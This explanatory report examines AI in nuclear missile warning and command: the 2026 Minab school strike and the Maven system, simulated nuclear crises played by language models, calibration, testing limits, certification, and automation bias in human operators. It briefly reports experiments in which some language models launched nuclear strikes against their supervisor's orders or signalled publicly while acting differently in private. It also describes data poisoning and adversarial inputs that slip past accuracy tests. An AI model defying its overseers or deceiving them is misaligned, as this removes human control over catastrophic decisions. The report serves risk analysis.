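Strategic Command could also get such tools through wider Pentagon programmes. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a strategy to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, with AI helping to make sense of the data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. They also list partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, and expect the companies' models to support existing military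 tools. These partnerships are not evidence that the companies' terms allow their models to be used for nuclear warning, or that anyone uses them that way.

### Intelligence analysis in the war with Iran

The evidence on AI in conventional war is much better. The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about 340 a day.

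Intelligence staff used the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. In earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare proposed target lists. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites Bloomberg interviews with people familiar with the Pentagon's review, who said Maven helped staff do much of this work in minutes.

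### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Most of what is publicly known about the Pentagon's own investigation comes from unnamed officials, especially those who spoke to Bloomberg for a September report.

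By their account, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

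The New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. But images from 2019 should have shown the football pitch that was visible in 2018. The pictures may have been older or less detailed than reported, or staff may have misread them.

Speed and staff cuts also contributed. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds, which officials said left less time for checks. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site, according to Zee News.

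Accounts of AI's role seem to conflict. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a similar view from former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign. By September, officials were listing heavy reliance on AI among the causes. Some staff had expected Maven to catch outdated or conflicting intelligence, but it did not do so before the strike.

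Both accounts can be right. There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose to attack the school, and Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. Staff could still have relied on the software to check the intelligence, even though Palantir had not promised that it would. Palantir has since added tools that look for inconsistencies and have reportedly found some anomalies.

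The public evidence on Minab shows that AI-assisted work did not catch an old human error, but not that AI produced the assessment that the school was a military site. It therefore supports a narrower lesson than the one Agahi draws, which is that relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence is dangerous.

It is not publicly known whether Claude processed any information about the school, what Maven displayed about the site, or whether anyone asked it to check the age of the intelligence. Someone familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that there was confusion at first about why the school was on the target list.

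The same kind of error could affect nuclear warning and planning. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the older target database and its delayed replacement, according to The Decoder, and Strategic Command relies on data from the same agency. A language model that accurately summarised an outdated entry could still give a false answer. Showing the date and source of each claim would help an analyst notice an old entry, but finding the 2019 note would have required access to the other system.

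### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments have tested how language models act as leaders in a crisis. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz summarise, five models played nations in simulations that included invasions and cyberattacks. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the risk.

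Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower in six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, then forecast the opponent's next move and stated its confidence. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

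No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

Deadlines were associated with large changes in the results. Against other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline (six of six) but only 33% with one (two of six). GPT-5.2 won no games without a deadline (none of four) and 75% with one (six of eight). The game counts are inferred from these percentages and each model's overall record. The numbers are small, and the scenarios also differed in what was at stake, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

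*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) widens this kind of evaluation to scenarios about the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

These results are weak evidence of how often a model would drop a caveat or count a source twice in a summary. Players in Payne's game have to choose an action and can win or lose, while a model summarising intelligence has no such choice to make. The players also know for certain what their opponent did, even if they do not know why, whereas intelligence analysts often have to work out whether an event happened. Payne's rules also make old events fade from the players' memory, except for major betrayals, so some of the mistrust may come from the design of the game.

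The assessment and forecasting stages are more relevant because they resemble an analyst's work. One model wrote that an opponent's mismatched signals meant either deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and added, "we should assume the former". A model that summarised intelligence this way would report a hostile plan and leave out the other explanation, which is the mistake PFIAB found in human estimates. The accidents are also a useful test of whether a model's assessment includes the possibility that an aggressive act might be unintended.

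Researchers could test a model directly by asking it to summarise a file of reports whose origins and meaning they already know. They could include duplicates, doubtful translations and contradictory reports, then count the lost caveats and false links in the summary. To test how well calibrated its forecasts are, they could ask for probabilities of real events that they can check later, such as missile tests and military exercises. They could also run the same file twice, once with an urgent deadline in the instructions, to see whether the deadline alone changes the model's estimate.

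## Rare events, deception and the limits of testing

Researchers can test a language model on reports whose meaning they already know, but they can't test a warning model on a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. The two atomic bombs used in 1945 were each dropped by a single aircraft on a country that had no missile warning system. Developers must therefore train and test warning models on other launches and on simulations, then judge how far the results apply to a real attack.

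Each of these substitutes leaves something out. A missile test usually involves one missile flying from a known range. Regional wars provide real salvos, such as Iran's first waves against Israel in 2025, but over much shorter distances than an attack on North America would. A simulation can include hundreds of long-range missiles, jamming and nuclear explosions that disturb radio signals, but its designers have to guess how these would look together to a sensor. The last atmospheric nuclear test was in 1980, more than 20 years before the first SBIRS sensor reached orbit.

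Developers of nuclear warning software have far fewer real cases to learn from than developers of medical software. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, a master's thesis (Falcone, 2019), explains machine learning through software that looks for cancer in scans. Experts label the training images, and developers measure the share of patients that the software diagnoses correctly. The software misses fewer cancers as it is given more scans. Falcone suggests that a model could similarly be used in nuclear command to recognise false positives in sensor data.

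The comparison with cancer-detection software works well for false positives, since warning crews deal with thousands of false tracks a month and developers can learn from them. It works much less well for missed attacks. A hospital eventually finds out about many of the cancers its software missed, but developers of warning systems have no records of missed nuclear attacks.

### A missile the model has not met

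A new missile is a simple case of distribution shift, because it produces data unlike the model's training data. Suppose a classifier was trained on missiles that burn for about three minutes and climb steeply. A rival then introduces one that burns for half as long and flies a lower, flatter path. The sensors get fewer detections before the motor burns out, and the missile's height and speed readings look more like those of some false tracks. The classifier therefore gives the new missile lower scores than it gave the old ones.

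The table shows how many of the new missiles a filter would discard if their average score dropped. It uses the invented filter from the earlier threshold example, set to remove 80% of false tracks.

| Drop in average score | New missiles discarded |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.5% |
| 2 standard deviations | 12% |
| 3 standard deviations | 44% |

The filter would still remove 80% of false tracks and keep more than 99.9% of the older missiles, so neither daily use nor a repeat of the original tests would reveal the problem.

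Measured losses of accuracy vary widely. Shaya's network lost most of its accuracy in new scenes, partly because it had relied on the backgrounds. But the detector in the Chinese air defence search still found every known site in a new region, where the sites probably had much the same layout as those in its training data. The loss therefore depends on whether the features a model relies on stay the same, and developers of deep networks often do not know which features those are. No public measurements of this kind appear to exist for missile tracks.

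Rule-based software has a similar weakness. Hruby and Miller explain that it fails in situations that engineers wrote no rule for, and that a learned model usually covers more situations if it has enough training data. But some rules rest on physics instead of past cases. A warhead coasting above the atmosphere follows the same laws of motion whatever missile launched it, so software can calculate its path without examples of that missile. A learned model has this advantage only if its designers build the physics into it. Even then, a weapon that glides and turns in the upper atmosphere would not follow the expected path.

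The usual remedy is to retrain the model. Mishra and Reiner note that AI built for a narrow task often needs retraining when its environment changes. But developers first need examples of the new missile, and its owner may test it only a few times before putting it into service.

### Confidence scores without outcomes

Ideally, a crew could tell from a classifier's scores when a track is unfamiliar. Crews can rely on the scores only if the classifier is well calibrated, which developers check by comparing its scores with what the tracks turned out to be. The table shows a hypothetical check on 1,700 past tracks.

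| Score | Tracks with that score | Real missiles among them | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 400 | 180 | 45% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 81 | 81% |

This classifier is overconfident at the top of the scale. About one in five tracks that score 0.99 are false, when it should be one in a hundred. Developers who know this can correct the display so that it shows 65% instead of 0.90. But even a rough check of the 0.90 score, to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, would take about 140 tracks with that score.

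Warning crews observe enough real launches to make this check for the claim "this is a missile", but for the claim "this is a nuclear attack", the last column would show 0% in every row. If a model had often given a high probability of attack, this record would prove it wrong. But the record can hardly confirm a low probability, or a high one that the model gives for the first time in a crisis.

Suppose three models put the average daily chance of a nuclear missile attack at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. About 24,000 days have passed since the first missile warning radars began operating in 1960. The chance of no attack in that time would be 9% under the first estimate, 79% under the second and 98% under the third. The absence of an attack is therefore evidence against the first model, but it barely helps distinguish between the other two, even though their estimates differ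 tenfold.

Distribution shift can also spoil calibration. If developers corrected the scores using data from older missiles, the correction may be wrong for a new one. A confident tone in a language model's written assessment is even harder to interpret than a score, because it does not correspond to any particular probability.

### Deliberate deception

An adversary can also create unfamiliar data on purpose, and decoys are the oldest way to do it. Hays writes that fusion software has to tell real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and false alarms caused by cyberattacks, while preserving warnings that independent sensors confirm. These aims conflict to some extent, because a model that classifies more strange data as deception will reject more decoys but also more real missiles that look strange.

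Other methods target the model itself. Hruby and Miller describe demonstrations in which a model misclassifies an image after changes too small for people to notice. Altering what a distant satellite records is much harder than editing a digital image, but an attacker who broke into the network behind the sensor would avoid that difficulty. No public evidence shows how often such an attack would work against missile warning data.

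Ordinary testing offers little protection against deception because it samples the inputs a system normally receives, while an attacker looks for the rare ones that cause a mistake. Even an image of just 8 by 8 pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10^154 possible versions. Developers could test billions of them without finding the one an attacker would choose.

An attacker can also corrupt the training data, a technique called data poisoning. Hruby and Miller warn that poisoning is often difficult to detect until the model makes a mistake. A poisoned model may work normally except in the cases the attacker targets, so a test of its average accuracy could miss the problem. Hays points out that poisoned training data or manipulated data streams could also affect systems that allies share.

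A rival can influence a warning model's training data without having access to it. Much of the data on a country's missiles comes from that country's own tests. The country knows that others are recording them, so it can choose which flight paths to show and which to save for a war. Even if developers protect their files against tampering, they cannot make the tests representative of a wartime attack.

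Forged video and audio could affect indications and warning, even though they would not change radar data. They could also influence a leader who had just watched a convincing clip of an enemy general ordering an attack. Detection software can help, but its value depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of forged clips and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 10 in every 1,000 clips are forged, only about 0.1% of the clips it passes are fakes. If half of all clips are forged during a crisis, that figure rises to 9.5%.

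In this example, a success rate from peacetime would badly mislead analysts even though the detector has not changed. Forgers also improve their methods, which adds distribution shift. Once forgeries are common, officials may dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.

It is safer to check what a clip shows against other evidence. If a video shows missiles leaving their silos, analysts can confirm or refute it within minutes with infrared satellite data. A recording of a leader planning an attack for next week is harder to check, and analysts would need to know who made it and how it reached them.

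### What a test without failures proves

Testing is good at finding common faults. If a model fails on one in ten launches of a certain type, 30 trials have a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure. Showing that a model rarely fails takes far more trials.

The earlier calculation for the false-track filter is an example of what statisticians call the rule of three. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

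The next table shows how many trials without a failure would support various limits. The last column assumes that each trial is a real launch, at the Missile Warning Center's rate of about 320 a month.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 320 launches a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
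| 1 in a million | 3 million | 780 years |

A single failure raises the last requirement from 3 million trials to about 4.7 million. If the developers fix the fault by retraining, they have a new model, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

False alarms are easier to test for because false tracks are common. At 6,500 tracks a month, 3 million would accumulate in about 38 years, but developers can replay tracks much faster than they were recorded. Even so, a system that raised a false alarm on one in a million tracks would raise one about every 13 years.

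The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the model will work. If developers simulate 3 million launches of 60 known missile types and the model detects them all, they have strong evidence about those 60 types, as the simulator represents them. But the test amounts to at most 60 trials of whether the model can detect a new type. Sixty successes are consistent with the model failing on up to 5% of new types, and even that figure assumes the new types differ from the old ones no more than the old ones differ from each other.

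There is little public evidence on how well today's nuclear command systems perform in tests. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines a Strategic Command instruction on testing, lists exercises such as simulated launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. The government keeps the performance figures secret. According to the institute, the instruction's framework does not cover the reliability of AI, and any updated methods for assessing it remain opaque. The listed exercises test whether launch orders get through, not whether a warning is true.

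### Nuclear certification

The US Air Force allows only certified items in nuclear operations. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), last amended in March 2026, requires both design and operational certification. Design certification covers the item itself, including its safety, compatibility with the weapon and technical instructions. Operational certification covers the unit that will use the item. The unit's members need training and reliability checks, and the unit has to pass an inspection.

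The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) sets rules for software that handles data used to target, arm, launch or authorise a nuclear weapon, monitor its use or make it safe. The rules also cover software that connects to such programs. This list does not name missile warning, and the government classifies its rules for certifying NC3 systems. The public manual therefore shows how strict nuclear certification can be, but it may not govern a warning classifier.

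For the most critical software, a team independent of the developers has to check that the program performs its authorised functions and nothing else. The team looks for sabotage as well as mistakes. It cannot belong to the same company as the developers, and its members have to wait at least three years before joining the development team on the same program. Finally, the team rebuilds the software from its source code and compares the result, bit for bit, with the version the developers delivered.

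A learned model would satisfy some of these requirements if its parameters were frozen. It would then comply with the manual's ban on software that modifies its own instructions, and a bit-for-bit comparison could show that the model in service is the one that passed testing.

Other requirements are harder to meet. Under the manual, data files and external parameters count as software if they affect what a weapon system does, so a neural network's learned weights would probably qualify. The manual also calls for all source code to be intelligible and easy to audit, but those weights are neither. Showing that the model does "nothing else" would be harder still, because nobody can list everything it might do.

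Retraining makes testing harder because it changes the model's parameters and so creates a new version. The Air Force permits only certified versions in service and rules out continuous delivery, the commercial practice of releasing frequent small updates, for nuclear critical software. At 320 launches a month, a live test to show a miss rate below one in 1,000 would take nine months, so a model retrained every six months would be replaced before its test was complete.

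Certification becomes harder still when a model depends on a changing network. The Department of the Air Force allows frequent updates to less critical programs, but only if the critical software does not process data from them, though it may send them data. A fusion model, by contrast, needs data from many sensors and programs, whose owners may update them at different times. An update that changes how a radar reports distance could cause distribution shift in the model's inputs even if the model itself has not changed.

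According to the manual, a component that supplies navigation data may need less independent checking if the weapon combines two independent sources that work on different physical principles. But the program that combines them will probably need the most demanding analysis. By the same reasoning, a fusion model would be among the parts of a warning system that need the closest checks, since it could introduce an error that affects both sensors' reports.

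If weapons software detects a serious fault, it can stop the signals that arm or launch the weapon and return to a safe state. The Air Force generally treats a failure to pass on a launch command as a problem of reliability, not of safety. A warning system has no equally safe state. If it shuts down during an attack, it may miss it, and if it raises an alarm whenever it has a fault, it may help start a war. The best it can do is alert the crew that it has failed, so that they can turn to the sensors directly.

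### Simulation, trial running, red teams and frozen versions

Simulation is the only way to rehearse a large attack, and it is useful for finding faults, but it can include only what its designers think of. Falcone makes this criticism of rule-based software, but it applies equally to a machine-learning model trained on simulated data. Developers can check part of the simulator by having it predict how an upcoming missile test will look to the sensors and comparing the prediction with the real data, though they cannot check a simulated hundred-missile attack this way.

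Developers can also run a new model on live data beside the old system, without crews seeing or acting on its output. In three years it would process about 11,500 real launches at the Missile Warning Center's rate. If it missed none, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its miss rate at about one in 3,800 for launches of that kind.

This is probably the best test for everyday conditions, because it uses the real mix of sensors, weather and false tracks. When the two systems disagree, analysts can often find out later from other intelligence which was right, but if both miss the same launch, there may be no disagreement to investigate. Three quiet years would also provide no evidence of how either system would perform in a war in which an enemy was attacking the sensors.

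Red teams, which play the attacker, are better suited to the problem of deception because they search for failures instead of waiting for them. Hays recommends red-team exercises, stress tests against hostile inputs and continuous verification, and names proprietary systems and excessive secrecy as obstacles. The Air Force's rules for independent verification would also help. For the most demanding checks, they bar the verification team from sharing its test methods with the developers, so the developers cannot train a model just to pass.

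A red team can prove that a model has a weakness by finding one. If it finds none, no equivalent of the rule of three shows how safe the model is, because the result depends on the team's skill, time and access. In 2021, Hruby and Miller judged that methods for testing and verifying military AI were at a very early stage. They wanted researchers to publish work on safer approaches where security allowed, which would let more people look for flaws. Hays describes a research programme that aims to certify how autonomous systems behave in hostile or unfamiliar settings, but it does not provide an established way to certify a warning model.

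Freezing a model keeps the test results valid for the version in service, but the model becomes outdated as missiles and sensors change. A sensible compromise would be to keep one frozen version in use while its successor runs beside it without authority, and to switch only after an independent team has checked the successor. This would be slow, and crews would need another way to assess a new missile in the meantime, such as physical calculations and direct access to the sensor data.

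Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, proposes a stricter approach, in which nuclear-armed states would stop integrating models into NC3 if a scoring system rated them high-risk. She reports that other specialists think deep learning could bring strategic benefits, though with substantial risks. The argument for a ban is stronger for language models than for narrow track classifiers. Developers can check a track classifier's output on its single task against thousands of real launches. But a language model can produce countless responses to almost any question, so even 3 million trials would cover only a tiny part of the output an analyst might see.

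## Automation bias in the people who read the output

Testing a model alone, even in three million trials, would not measure how well a crew works with it. A mediocre classifier can be safe enough if crews reliably catch its mistakes, but crews add very little protection if they accept whatever is on the screen. Officials and contractors who want AI in missile warning usually say that people will check its output, so safety depends heavily on how well people do that.

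Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong alert or instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. A warning officer would make an error of commission by reporting a false track because a classifier had labelled it real, and an error of omission by overlooking a real missile because the classifier had labelled it false.

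Complacency is a more general loss of watchfulness than automation bias, often because nothing has gone wrong for a long time. A night guard at a quiet warehouse can be complacent without any machine. Complacency makes errors of omission more likely, but even an alert officer can show automation bias by trusting a classifier over a radar screen that contradicts it.

People can also distrust a reliable system, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the result under extreme stress. Frequent false alarms also encourage distrust. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots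 complied less with a traffic alert as it became more prone to false alerts. Missile warning crews deal with far more false tracks than real ones, so they have good reason to become distrustful too.

### Students and pilots in simulators

In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

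Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

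The aid announced 94% of events, but these students' average estimate was 81%. People can therefore underestimate a machine's reliability and still follow it when it is wrong. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

The aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpit design. The aid raised scores by about 13 percentage points on the 88 events it handled correctly and lowered them by about 52 points on the 12 it got wrong. If the students had kept relying on it to the same degree, its advantage would have disappeared at an error rate of about one in five. The break-even error rate is much lower for missile warning, because one false report of an attack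 could do more harm than the benefit of quickly dismissing thousands of tracks.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Telling the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this correlation does not show that feeling accountable made them check more.

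When they explained their decisions, some pilots also "remembered" expected signs that had not been there. An officer who did this in a missile warning conference might sincerely report a radar confirmation that did not exist. The other participants would need to see the sensor record to discover the mistake.

### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias on a military task by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

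People with the least knowledge of and experience with AI changed their answers 20% of the time after advice from the AI. The rate rose to 25% among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, though. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice. The most knowledgeable could have changed their answers less often because they had better judgment or because they were more distrustful. The survey offers some support for better judgment. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of answer changes that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background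 increased.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The paper's other rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right.

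The paper suggests that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. Cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than over-trust. The number of trials casts doubt on this. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and 44% of rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 519 trials, almost the same as the 516 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include cadets whose first answer was correct and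 who kept it when the AI agreed. This is not distrust, so the true rate of algorithm aversion is probably much lower.

The same problem affects the rates of 8% and 18%. Wrong advice could not change a person's first answer if that answer was already wrong and matched the advice, so the rates probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, especially among the public, who made more mistakes of their own.

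### How far the results apply to a warning crew

Warning crews have far more training than students at a simulator, and they know a mistake could be catastrophic. They also follow written procedures and consult colleagues. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked the sensors directly and found no attack. These are reasons to expect fewer errors of commission than in the experiments, at least when a warning is serious enough to prompt a conference.

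Errors of omission are a greater concern. The aid in Skitka's simulator was wrong on 12% of events, so its users had regular reminders to watch the gauges. A good missile filter might make no visible mistake during an officer's posting. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. As a filter improves, crews may therefore become less able to catch its remaining mistakes.

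The tests with aircraft shapes provide no evidence about omission errors, because participants always received either advice or a message that none was available. Each participant also worked alone for a few minutes, whereas an officer might use the same display for years.

None of these experiments tested a language model. The advice was only "friendly" or "enemy", but a language model can support a wrong conclusion with several paragraphs of plausible reasons. Kahn and colleagues note that today's AI errors often look plausible. Intelligence staff may also trust software to do checks it was never meant to do, as some reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab.

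Governments' incentives matter as well as individual psychology. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) accept that well-designed automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and reduce accidents, but they warn that users of an opaque warning system could surrender their judgment to it in a crisis. They expect such risks to be most acceptable to states that fear losing their ability to retaliate. These states might also have the most anxious crews, although no experiment has tested how fear of a first strike affects trust in a warning system.

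### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow. By the usual account, the computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov later said that the satellites had shown the rockets "with the highest degree of certainty" (Sankaran, 2019, *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*). He nevertheless reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

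Of the several reasons Petrov gave for his doubt, the small number of missiles was the strongest evidence. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said. This was knowledge about strategy that the satellite data did not contain. Suppose that one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few. By Bayes' rule, the small number would then reduce the odds of an attack 50-fold.

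Petrov's reasoning would have failed against an accidental launch, or an attack that began with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders. By the usual account, he also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The system's newness was a fair reason for doubt, but the lack of radar confirmation was little evidence of a false alarm until enough time had passed for missiles to rise above the radars' horizon.

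Petrov also said that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut and did not want to be responsible for a third world war. The fear of starting a war is a good reason to set a higher threshold of evidence for reporting an attack, though it is not evidence about whether the missiles are real. A machine's confidence score cannot determine how high that threshold should be.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

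During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice of using the automated settings by default made the problem worse.

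Differences in their situations may help explain why Petrov doubted his warning system and Patriot crews trusted theirs. Petrov's system reported five missiles, which made little sense as the start of a nuclear war, and he feared starting one by believing the report. A Patriot crew has less outside knowledge with which to challenge its display, because a single aircraft that the software has mistaken for a missile can look much like a real missile. The crew also has reason to fear ignoring a warning, since its members or the soldiers they protect may be killed if it waits.

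Petrov's success shows that a person can catch a serious machine error, but not how often people would. One success in one trial is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. An officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night and during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but would miss a real attack. Commanders would need to test an officer on both simulated attacks and false alarms to judge how well the officer can tell them apart.

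A good outcome can even follow from a lack of information. About six weeks after Petrov's decision, Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, recommended against raising American readiness when parts of the Soviet forces went on alert during Able Archer. Sankaran notes that the president's intelligence advisory board later called this "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but on instinct.

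### When an analyst repeats the machine's mistakes

In an illustrative example, a machine passes 20% of false alarms, and an analyst working alone would pass 10%. An alarm reaches the commander only if both pass it. If their errors were independent, 2% of false alarms would reach the commander (20% × 10%).

Now suppose the analyst can see the machine's result and accepts 40% of the false alarms it has passed. Then 8% get through (20% × 40%), little better than the 10% for the analyst alone. The table shows the outcome for 1,000 false alarms, of which the machine passes 200.

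| Share of those 200 that the analyst accepts | False alarms that reach the commander |
|---|---|
| 10%, if errors are independent | 20 |
| 25% | 50 |
| 40% | 80 |
| 50% | 100, the same as the analyst alone |
| 65% | 130 |

Students in Skitka's experiment followed 65% of the wrong instructions an automated aid gave them. An analyst who followed wrong AI output at that rate would get worse results with the AI than without it, though a trained analyst would probably do better than the students.

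The commander may also misjudge what agreement between the machine and the analyst means. Suppose both would always report a real attack. If their errors were independent, their agreement would multiply the odds of an attack by 50 (1 ÷ 0.02). At the 40% acceptance rate, it multiplies them by only 12.5 (1 ÷ 0.08). A commander who assumed the analyst had checked independently would put the odds four times too high.

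A 40% acceptance rate would not by itself prove automation bias, because the 200 false alarms that the machine misclassified may look more like real missiles, and the analyst might have accepted many of them anyway. Commanders could test this by giving some analysts the same 200 alarms without the machine's results. If those analysts accepted 30%, the difficulty of the cases would explain most of the rise from 10% to 40%. Training analysts to question the machine's results would then help much less than giving them another source of data.

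Errors of omission combine in a similar way. If the machine fails to flag one real missile in 100, and an analyst misses 3% of those unflagged missiles, the rate at which Skitka's unaided students missed events, both will miss about one missile in 3,300. At the aided students' rate of 41%, both will miss about one in 250.

### Training, labels and judging first

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Instructors told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and told a second group that they had to check them. They told a third group about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with each instruction.

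Students who learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who could check and 3.31 for students who had to check. Explaining the bias helped, but the students who learned about it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The "Verify" prompt had no measurable effect, and no remedy significantly reduced errors of omission.

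Adding a second person did not help either. The co-pilot in each pair had to solve 75 multiplication problems while helping to monitor the display, so this was a demanding test of teamwork. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among pilots in a parallel NASA study of two-person crews. Nuclear command relies on second opinions at many points, and these results suggest that another officer adds little protection if both look at the same output. Giving the second officer only the raw sensor data might help more.

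The evidence on general education about AI is less direct. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so their education may not be the reason. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about the effect of a little knowledge, a short introductory course could even make complete beginners trust AI too much.

Explanations are a popular remedy for automation bias, and the Defense Innovation Unit requires transparent reasoning in its planned threat-identification tool. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are simplistic or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. They report that the best designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. For a missile track, this could mean showing users the radar measurements instead of a paragraph explaining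 the model's confidence.

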